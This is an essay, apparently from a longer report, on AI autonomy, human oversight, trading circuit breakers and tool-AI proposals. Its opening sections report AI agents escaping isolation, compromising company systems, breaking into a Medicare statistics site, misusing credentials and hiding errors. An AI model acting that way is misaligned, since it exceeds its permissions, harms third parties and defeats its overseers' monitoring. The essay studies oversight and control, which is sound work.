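OpenAI had to decide several times in 2026 how much to slow down after its agents caused trouble. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted, and OpenAI's tests had missed some of the kinds of failure that occurred. The company restored access after adding new tests and monitoring.

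A more serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that during internal security tests, agents with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new monitoring that would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert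 was a false alarm, they had to pause the run.

OpenAI's safety policy also promised to "halt further development" of a model with "Critical" abilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote this policy voluntarily, though European law now requires leading developers to have one. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its new model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. The model was on sale within days. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that customers used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. In practice, the promise to halt set conditions for release, and OpenAI decided whether it had met them.

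### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to reconstruct an incident that Australia learned about in September. Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On June 19, the agent broke into a website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

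OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching through billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for another nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

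Requiring a person to approve every action would not have been practical here. Reviewing a billion runs at one second each would take one person about 32 years of nonstop work. At that scale, a developer has to rely on automatic limits and on monitoring that detects a breach in less than two months.

OpenAI disclosed more cases in September. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* lists unreleased models that hid errors, misused login credentials and moved files online. The framework commits the company to a formal process for reporting such incidents, which might shorten the next reporting delay.

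### The September pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

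Safety was probably a real reason for the pause and the delay, but the company was also under other pressures. Employees had resigned, former researchers had issued public warnings, and the company was short of computing power. It announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

When training resumed, some of the rules had changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous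 as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Brief restraint, or tighter limits?

These events may show that AI companies restrain themselves only briefly. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose more than a quarter of that lead by stopping all its work for 25 days. OpenAI's pauses covered only part of its work, so they probably delayed it less, but a year-long pause would delay it much more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, though Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult. In October OpenAI also called for governments to change companies' incentives, which suggests that it did not expect voluntary action to be enough.

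The evidence better fits the other reading, that companies are giving agents more autonomy inside tighter limits. After the September pause, OpenAI kept its most advanced training off the internet instead of fully returning to its old methods. Anthropic stopped asking people to approve each command but added an automatic check, which some of those people had previously worked without. Firms that let an agent read a database but not change it have made a similar choice.

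Neither reading meets the five conditions for restraint, because no company kept a less autonomous agent for years when a better one worked. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. OpenAI held back a more persistent model, but it did so because the model did not yet meet OpenAI's own safety standard.

These limits are weak because the companies set them, test them and can remove them. They have also had little time to hurt business. A model trained offline may be worse at research that depends on the live web, so a rival that trains online could win customers. If OpenAI loses business over this and still keeps its training offline, that will support the second reading much more strongly than a few months of new rules can.

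## What separates the cases that held from those that gave way

Stock trading offers a precedent for putting automatic limits on AI agents. When a sudden crash alarmed US regulators in 2010, computers were already making most of the individual trading decisions. The regulators let the computers keep making those decisions but limited what the computers could do.

### Stock trading after the humans left

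Americans used to trade shares face to face on an exchange floor or by phone with a dealer. Mahoney and Rauterberg, in *The Regulation of Trading Markets*, describe how automatic matching of buy and sell orders replaced most of this within about 15 years. By 2010 order rates could exceed 1,000 a second. At that rate, a firm would have needed a thousand people working at once for a person to spend one second on each order.

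At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, an investment firm started using an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) valued them at over $4 billion. The algorithm had no price or time limits, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Orders to buy these futures had fallen from about 100,000 contracts that morning to under 50,000, then dropped to about 1,000 soon after 2:40. Prices fell 5% in five minutes. Futures prices then recovered, but hundreds of stocks and funds briefly fell to absurd prices, some as low as a penny.

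CME Group (2010), which ran the futures exchange, objected that the firm's order was only 1.3% of the day's trading and that the exchange's automatic controls had worked. But the order was larger than all the buy orders waiting when the selling began. That comparison isn't exact either, because new buy orders kept arriving, but it helps explain how one seller could have so much effect.

Human judgment did little to stop the fall. Many firms stopped trading because they had hit their own risk limits or because their staff couldn't tell whether the prices were real. They stopped at different times, which left sellers without buyers. According to Berman, nobody would spend $25 million on Procter & Gamble shares at 23% below their earlier price, though the shares rose by more than 25% within minutes of reaching their low.

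The SEC therefore approved a pause that applied to everyone at once whenever a large stock moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands replaced it in 2013. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* lists their original widths as 5% either side of the recent price for large stocks and 10% for others, with wider bands around the opening and close. Exchanges block trades outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, they stop trading in that stock for five minutes.

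The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the bands permanent. It cites evidence that they reduced extreme price swings, and that when a stock hit its band, the episode ended within five seconds over 90% of the time, before anyone could do much. One study found more pauses and cancelled trades among smaller stocks, possibly because of a flaw that the exchanges later fixed.

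### Checks before an order reaches the market

Some brokers had been giving customers "naked" access to exchanges, with no checks on their orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this. It requires brokers to run checks that block orders if they look like mistakes or exceed a preset financial limit. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which would add up to $720 million in two minutes. The rule covers every broker, so a careful one doesn't lose customers to a rival that skips the checks.

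The broker Knight Capital broke the rule a year after it took effect. On August 1, 2012, a software error made Knight send more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. SEC (2013) found that Knight had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. At the average rate of loss, a check that stopped the system after a minute would have saved about $450 million. Before the market opened, Knight's staff had also received 97 automated emails identifying an error, but they did not act on them.

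An error at Citigroup in London ten years later allows a more direct comparison between human approval and automatic limits. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the system produced 711 warnings in a pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode most of them without reading them all, which the system allowed.

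Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, by the FCA's figures, and an algorithm began selling the rest. It had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. The Prudential Regulation Authority pointed out that a hard limit on an order's total value would have blocked the whole order, and that Citigroup's New York desk had one. But the trader did catch the mistake, which two monitoring teams had missed.

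People still handle exceptions. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, recommends that staff record why they released an order that a check had flagged, and that a supervisor review their reasons. The New York Stock Exchange also kept its floor traders. When it closed the floor in 2020 because of covid, pricing errors in its stocks rose by 2–6%, according to a study described in Manne (2023), *Not so fast, robots*. Keeping the traders isn't an example of restraint, because the exchange has a commercial reason to keep people who make its prices more accurate.

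Requiring human approval of every trade to prevent crashes would have meant giving up much of the benefit of algorithmic trading. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved markets in normal conditions, although some kinds may make a crisis worse. Price bands mostly take effect in abnormal conditions, so they give up less of the benefit. But a band that is too narrow also blocks genuine price changes. Participants at an SEC roundtable in September 2026 made that complaint about bands proposed for round-the-clock trading (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

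Trading is unusually easy to limit this way because a program can compare an order's price and size with a limit almost instantly, and exchanges can cancel some bad trades afterward. A sedation machine's mistakes are harder to recognize and may be impossible to undo.

### Seventeen cases compared

The table describes each case at the time somebody decided whether to keep the human. A "yes" in any of the seven middle columns should make it more likely that the human stays. The entries are judgments, and several are debatable.

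The labels "held", "gave way" and "untested" depend on the five conditions for restraint. "Left" means that there was no clear period of restraint before the human was removed. The table omits insulin pumps and Level 3 cars, where the human is a customer rather than a paid worker.

| Human role | Gatekeeper before use | High harm share | Small cost gap | Group able to refuse | Rule binds all rivals | Breaches easy to see | Autonomous option unproven | Outcome |
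|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second airline pilot | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Flight engineer, 1981 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Gave way |
| US freight conductor | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Rio Tinto train driver | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Left |
| East Coast dockworker | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Untested |
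| Elevator operator, 1950s | Partly | Unclear | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Left |
| Anesthetist (Sedasys) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Untested |
| Doctor reading diabetic eye exams | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Left |
| Last radiologist on mammograms | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Doctor renewing prescriptions, Utah | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Partly | Yes | Too recent |
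| Taxi driver, Phoenix, 2020 | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Yes | Left |
| Taxi driver, New York | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Too recent |
| Truck driver, California | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Nuclear launch officer | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Untested |
| Drone pilot or missile-defense crew | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly left |
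| Person approving a coding agent's actions | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Left |
| Stock trader | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Left |

Restraint clearly held in only one case, the freight conductor, and even there, one-person crews are arguably unproven on long trains. It clearly gave way in one, the flight engineer. In most other cases where the human remains, the machine either wasn't ready or wouldn't have saved its user much.

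### Testing the conditions

Whether the machine is proven best separates the cases that held from those that gave way. The human was removed in six of the eight cases with a proven machine. The exceptions are East Coast docks, where automation may save little, and New York taxis, where the decision is less than a year old. The human stayed in five of the six cases with an unproven machine. Phoenix is the exception, because Arizona didn't require Waymo to show that its cars were safer before they carried the public without drivers.

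Gatekeepers seem to delay the replacement of humans until there is evidence to review, but not to prevent it. Nine cases had a gatekeeper, and humans were replaced in three of them: the flight engineer, Rio Tinto's drivers and the doctors who read eye exams. In all three, the regulator first had test results or an operating record to review. Phoenix had no gatekeeper to require such evidence.

A high harm share doesn't separate the cases. Four of the seven firms that would pay for most of the damage still removed the human. Liability gives a firm reason to keep the human only if the firm thinks the human makes the system safer, and Rio Tinto and the maker of the eye exam had reason to think otherwise. A firm can also misjudge the danger. Knight paid for its own trading losses but had not built the check that would have limited them.

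People often keep their jobs when more autonomy would bring little benefit, but by definition this isn't restraint. Sometimes the benefit is small because the technology is immature, as at automated ports that move containers more slowly than conventional ones. In other cases the reason has nothing to do with the technology. The sedation machine Sedasys was cheap, but insurers would have kept the savings. A country with missiles on submarines gains little from launching faster, because those missiles can survive a first strike.

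In all five cases where a rule required every competitor to keep a human, the human stayed. This is unsurprising, since nobody can legally remove a human whom the law requires. It matters more who can lift the rule, and on what grounds. Utah waived its rules for prescription renewals over its medical board's objections, while the US aviation regulator ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let some small jets fly with a single pilot.

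Restraint is also hard to sustain when outsiders can't see who is breaking it. Breaches were hard to see in four cases. Of these, only the nuclear launch officers have fully kept their role, because removing them would gain so little. In the stock market, for example, Berman's team needed three months to assemble the data for one afternoon. Easy detection isn't enough, though, since elevators lost their operators even though anyone could see when one was missing.

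That leaves groups able to refuse, which in these cases are mostly unions. In the table, only dockworkers, freight conductors and New York's taxi drivers kept their roles even though the machine was at least partly proven and no regulator had limited it as narrowly as Sedasys was limited. All three had a group able to refuse and a rule that covered all or many of their employers' competitors, and breaches of that rule were easy to see. The flight engineers also had a strong union, but no rule required every airline to employ them.

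### Does restraint end when the machine is as safe?

The flight engineers are the best evidence that it does. In the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) had "no doubt" that those who wanted to keep a third crew member in the cockpit were genuinely worried about safety, but still judged the position unnecessary.

In 1980, US airlines made more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident. Jets with two-person cockpit crews made 42% of the scheduled passenger departures, or roughly 1.7 million flights. At the usual 95% confidence level, one such year can't rule out a fatal accident rate as high as one in 560,000 flights, but these jets' full record was much longer.

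The airlines could build this record only because the law let them fly with crews of two. By 1981, all but two of the airlines that flew the Boeing 737 flew it with crews of two. If every jet had needed a crew of three, the task force would have had only simulators and opinions to go on. It noticed that pilots used to crews of three doubted that crews of two were as safe, while pilots used to crews of two thought they were.

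A rule that binds everyone can therefore last partly because it keeps anyone from gathering the evidence that would end it. This may be happening with freight trains, since large US railroads have almost no record of running long trains with one person. Rio Tinto avoided the problem by testing its driverless system with drivers still in the cab, but that works only if the machine can do the whole job while the human watches. Such a test wouldn't show how a lone engineer copes with a breakdown.

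New York's taxis and the East Coast docks suggest that evidence of equal safety may not be enough if nobody has promised to act on it. The pilots' union agreed in advance to accept the task force's answer, and the FDA told the maker of Sedasys which results would let it drop the on-site anesthesia professional. New York's legislature made no such commitment, and the dockworkers' ban ends on a set date regardless of the injury figures.

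Airline pilots may now be less willing to make that promise. In 1981 the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says a two-person crew was "rigorously tested and proven to be safe" before the union changed its position. But IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts whether the dangers of flying with one pilot could "ever be effectively addressed". Going from two pilots to one is a much bigger step than removing the third crew member, so IFALPA's doubt could be an honest reading of the evidence. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) predicts that pressure for smaller crews will continue.

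### What so few cases can show

Comparisons like this go back to John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill suggested looking for two cases that are alike in every way except one. If their outcomes differ, that one difference is probably part of the cause. Mill thought this would rarely work for societies, because they always differ in many ways.

The cases of freight conductors and flight engineers differ in the strength of the evidence, the kind of vehicle and the decade, as well as in the rule on rivals. Competition after deregulation may have done as much as the safety record to remove the engineers.

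With so few clear outcomes, some condition will probably seem to explain them just by chance. Suppose each of the seven conditions were a coin toss unrelated to whether restraint lasts. There would still be about an 87% chance that at least one was present in the single case that held and absent from the single case that gave way. Seven yes-or-no conditions can also combine in 128 ways, and 17 cases can cover at most 17 of them.

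Many of the conditions also occur together. In four of the five cases with a group able to refuse, a rule also covered all or many rivals. Strong unions may have won these rules, or dangerous industries may attract both unions and regulators. The table isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Choosing cases by their outcome causes a different problem. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed this in 1990 by testing the idea that developing countries grow faster when governments suppress unions. The pattern appeared in a few famous successes, such as South Korea and Taiwan, but largely disappeared when she looked at many more countries. Airline pilots, who stayed, and elevator operators, who disappeared, are similarly famous cases. The table leaves out thousands of jobs that machines took over without an argument, so we can't use the share of its cases in which the human stayed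 to estimate how common restraint is.

The sample is small, but it can still refute sweeping claims. The case of the flight engineers shows that a strong union and a safety regulator don't always preserve a human job. Freight conductors show that a job can also survive when cutting it would save a lot of money.

The order of events within a case can also be better evidence than a comparison between cases. Deregulation can explain why airlines wanted smaller crews, but it is a much weaker explanation of why the pilots' union stopped opposing smaller crews once the task force had reported.

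## Can tool-AI proposals supply these conditions?

In the comparison table, only one of the seven conditions that should help keep a human in place was even partly met for the person who approves a coding agent's actions: the company might have to pay for some of the harm. Supporters of tool AI want governments to create most of the other conditions by law.

### From an idea to a legal plan

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute, an early AI-safety group, for overlooking tool AI. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggested getting superhuman abilities from many services, each with a limited task, instead of one general agent. Neither was backed by a law to stop companies from building agents.

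*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a tool-AI proposal that uses three properties to assess an AI: autonomy, generality (the range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a system that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre expects the worst dangers from AI that is strong in all three.

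For those systems, Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes liability that is both strict and "joint and several", meaning victims can collect the whole sum from any company responsible. If an agent did $100 million of harm and the start-up that ran it had only $20 million, victims could collect the other $80 million from the company that created the model. This would help with start-ups such as Doctronic, which may be too small to pay for a large loss. Executives would also be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

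To claim the safe harbor, a developer would have to make a safety case that its system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve that case. A system could also qualify if it were trained and run with less than a tenth of the computation Aguirre would allow, and its developer would only have to supply credible estimates of the computation used.

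But no company can pay for the largest disasters. Aguirre accepts that liability is unsuited to risks on that scale, and supports it mainly because legislatures could pass liability laws sooner than they could set up a regulator.

### Risk tiers and computation caps

The regulator would sort AI systems into five tiers, which Keep the Future Human sets out in an appendix.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before use |
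|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, plus requirements such as an off switch that nobody can remove |
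| RT-4 | Above either computation cap | Banned | Banned |

Aguirre counts GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. A coding agent of late 2026 would presumably be in RT-3, since it can work at expert level on long tasks in many fields. Its developer would need a government's approval before training a successor. Developers now decide for themselves whether to train, as OpenAI did when it paused and resumed training in September.

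The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A cluster of chips working at the speed cap would reach the training cap in about 116 days. The training total includes the computation behind any AI-written training data, so a company could not get under the cap by training a small model on the outputs of a huge one. RT-4 would stay banned until countries agreed to raise the caps.

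Much of the enforcement would rely on specialized chips. Each chip would sign messages with a secret key, and an inspector could check its location by timing its replies. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometers away. A chip could also be designed to stop working unless a "governor" regularly renewed its permission. The governor would by default be the company that sold the chip, but several bodies could share the job, with any three of five having to agree, for example.

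Aguirre thinks this is practical because so few companies are involved. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips.

### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is trying to build an AI that is clearly a tool rather than an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals, and could affect the world only by answering questions with probabilities. Its main proposed uses are helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely.

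*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the part that makes the predictions. Ordinary chatbots learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human aims such as self-preservation. The predictor would instead learn from records of the form "this author claimed X", and would treat the truth of X as one possible explanation for the claim. Its training would never reward it for what happened after somebody used its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning toward outcomes in the world, which developers use to train many agents.

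The paper proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any training score, counting all possible predictors with about that score. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

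Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor would have to give false answers to many questions, in a coordinated way, to cause a serious disaster. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Both expectations rest on argument rather than measurement. The paper also gives requirements for separating claims from facts but no finished method for doing so. The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build around the predictor.

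A separate check decides whether to release each answer. It compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. Suppose answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The odds rise about tenfold, from 1:999 to 1:99, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. If the operator has set the limit at 2, the system withholds the answer.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026), two months after receiving computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' riskiest actions.

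A good guardrail could make firms less likely to keep a human reviewer. It reduces the harm an unsupervised agent does, which also reduces ΔH, the extra harm from removing the reviewer. That may still be a good result, as it was when exchanges put automatic limits on trading programs, but the guardrail makes agents easier to adopt and does not replace them with tools.

LawZero is also working on agents. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that "agentic extensions" are part of LawZero's current research. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview recorded in April, reports that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, Bengio thinks such agents might even be more capable than today's because they would reason more clearly. Critics said the method could work less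 well in practice and arrive after other companies have moved too far ahead.

### A permanent rule or a delay?

Many people who like tool AI seem to want it only temporarily. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, published a scenario in which society gets many of the benefits of advanced AI from systems with little autonomy. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after consulting 13 experts, including Aguirre. Nearly everyone they interviewed preferred this future, at least in the near term.

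A reader objected that only one of 39 respondents to a survey on the same forum wanted to ban AI agents. Someone from the project replied that the experts saw tool AI as "mostly interim" and might have reacted differently to a permanent version. The experts valued it because society could still build more autonomous AI later, after learning to use the tools.

A temporary rule needs less from governments than a permanent one, but it gives companies a reason to prepare for its end. A developer that expected agents to become legal in five years might keep training them privately. Aguirre would limit this by requiring approval before training as well as before sale.

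Supporters also differ on what counts as human control. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* says people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A company that deliberately handed all its invoices to an agent could claim to meet that standard. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* is stricter, saying that people should stay closely involved and keep the important decisions, and that any autonomy the system has needs a guarantee that gives a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre still argues for tools under human control, backed by liability and limits on access.

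### What each measure would supply

Aguirre's measures correspond to four of the seven conditions in the comparison table.

| Condition | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High harm share | Strict, joint and several liability | Companies can't pay for the largest disasters |
| Gatekeeper before use | Licensing by tier | The license covers a model, which customers use in many ways |
| Breaches easy to see | Controls built into chips | They show how much a chip computed, but not whether a person approved the result |
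| Rule binds all rivals | Treaty and international agency | The United States and China both have to want it |
| Small cost gap | None | |
| Group able to refuse | Partly, if several governors share control of chips | They can stop computation, but have no role in how a firm staffs its work |
| Autonomous option unproven | None, though developers would have to prove safety | |

The treaty would start with an American pause, in which the United States would ask companies to stop training runs above the cap. It could end the pause if other countries refused to follow. The countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement, with an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that stayed out would have trouble buying the best chips.

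Aguirre argues that rivals might agree because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would take power away from whoever built it, so a country would gain nothing by building it first. If governments believed this, the loss from letting a rival go first (D) would be close to zero, as it is for automated nuclear launch. But the argument doesn't cover ordinary agents that write software or process claims, because a country that banned them while its rivals used them would lose money every year.

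### When a firm would keep its reviewer

Liability is the measure that most directly affects whether a firm replaces a human reviewer with an agent. Suppose an insurance company pays someone to check an AI system's decisions on claims. Dropping the reviewer would save S = $80,000 a year, after paying for extra software. The expected harm to customers is $100,000 a year with the reviewer and $300,000 without. This example leaves out approval costs and lost sales.

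If the company pays the same share λ of the harm either way, it keeps the reviewer when

80,000 < λ × (300,000 − 100,000),

so λ has to be more than 40%. Now suppose the law lets the company pay only 20% of the harm while it has a reviewer, and a larger share λ₁ once the agent acts alone. The company keeps the reviewer when

80,000 < 300,000λ₁ − 20,000,

so λ₁ has to be more than about 33%. The safe harbor makes the reviewer a little easier to keep, but it can't make up for a large enough saving.

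| Yearly saving from removing the reviewer | Share needed, same either way | Share needed without a reviewer, if 20% with one |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 40% | 33% |
| $180,000 | 90% | 67% |
| $300,000 | Over 100% | Over 100% |

If removing the reviewer saves more than $280,000, the company will do it even if it has to pay for all the harm the agent does. Only a penalty larger than the harm, such as punitive damages, would change its decision. The saving could easily reach that level if the agent handles more claims when it doesn't have to wait for approval.

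The safe harbor can also reward a company for keeping a reviewer who prevents very little harm. If the reviewer prevented only 13.6% of the harm, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the expected harm with the reviewer would be about $259,000, and no equal share up to 100% would make the reviewer worth the $80,000. With the safe harbor, the company would keep the reviewer at any λ₁ above 44%, mostly for the legal discount.

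Aguirre's version avoids that problem because its test for "passive" depends on what the model can do, regardless of the customer's staffing. But his strict liability also falls on the companies that create and host models rather than on their users. In the example, the insurance company might pay nothing extra under the new law unless the developer passed the cost on.

Suppose the developer pays for all the harm and charges each customer for the harm it expects from that customer's use. Dropping the reviewer would then cost the insurance company $200,000 more, so it would keep the reviewer. If the developer charged every customer the same, dropping the reviewer would save the company $80,000. To set separate prices, the developer has to know which customers really check the work. Anthropic, for example, couldn't see whether its customers' staff reviewed an agent's actions later. A developer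 could ask for records of the checks, but a busy reviewer can produce a perfect record by clicking "approve" every time.

### Turning a tool into an agent

The most common objection to tool AI is that anyone can turn it into an agent. A short program prompts the model for what somebody with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats. The combined system acts as an agent even though the model only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility themselves in their 2025 paper, and Keep the Future Human concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that isn't easy to convert into an agent.

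Aguirre suggests two technical remedies: training models to be poor at planning, and building systems that don't answer questions about what to do. Either would help, but each would remove an ability customers want. Even Karnofsky's route planner answers a question about what to do.

The legal remedy is more convincing. Under Keep the Future Human's tiers, a system counts as strongly autonomous if somebody can easily make it so. A developer could not avoid RT-3 by selling an easily converted model as a chatbot, and regulators would not have to watch every customer. Models that anyone can download would get no exemption, because users can remove their safeguards. But few highly capable general models would still qualify as tools, so the plan would restrict much more than agents.

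Bengio and colleagues rely on a guardrail that judges each question and answer, and they say it has to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A company that hosts the model can run such a guardrail and cut off a customer who is building something dangerous, but it loses that control once people can download the model.

Even then, a whole task can be too risky when each answer is within its limit. If each of 1,000 steps adds a 0.01% chance of harm, every step may pass, but the chance of harm over the whole task is about 10%. The guardrail would need to assess the whole plan, including earlier steps. LawZero intends its guardrail to examine an agent's history. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to scheme, so other software would have to supply that history.

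Another reply is that a converted tool may be a poor agent. Reinforcement learning has given agents much of their skill at long tasks, and a model without it might lose track or repeat mistakes. If so, a rule about training would be more useful than a rule about use, and easier to check. Aguirre describes a chip feature that would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation used to produce a model. An inspector could use this proof to confirm that a developer had not trained a model to act, whereas no chip can show whether a customer's reviewer is attentive. But this reply holds only if models trained just to predict make weak agents, which Bengio hopes to disprove.

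### Savings that keep growing and uses that keep multiplying

Gwern's argument that competition favors agents is a problem for any plan that leaves agents cheaper than tools. Aguirre mainly answers that tools would provide most of what people want from AI. Many of the best systems for science are already narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4. Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would come later without more powerful AI, and calls this "a real cost", but thinks people can wait for the benefits until somebody can build such AI safely.

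This is a good argument about what society would lose, but it doesn't remove a firm's temptation to use an agent. Suppose a person takes ten hours to write a report at $60 an hour, which costs $600. With a tool, the report takes one hour and $2 of computing, which costs $62. An agent produces it alone for $5. The tool provides 90% of the possible saving, but once every firm has it, a firm that switches to the agent can produce reports for a twelfth of what its rivals pay. By then the public already has most of the benefit, but the firm still has a strong reason to remove the last hour of human work.

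The number of uses is also a problem for the gatekeeper. Aguirre cites aviation and drug regulators as examples of what AI needs, but they approve one aircraft design or one drug at a time. The FDA could judge the diabetic eye exam from a single study because the software did one job. If an agent does 500 kinds of work and each needs 1,000 checked cases, its developer has to collect 500,000 cases and may release a new model before finishing.

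Aguirre would therefore license the model itself based on its general ability, with extra scrutiny for especially dangerous subjects such as virology. A single agency could manage this because few companies train the largest models. The agency could refuse to license a model that helps people make weapons or resists being shut down, but it could not easily tell whether an agent was as safe as the reviewer at a particular insurance company. That kind of comparison decided whether airliners kept flight engineers. Existing regulators of medicine, finance and transport would still have to make those judgments.

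### The caps and today's models

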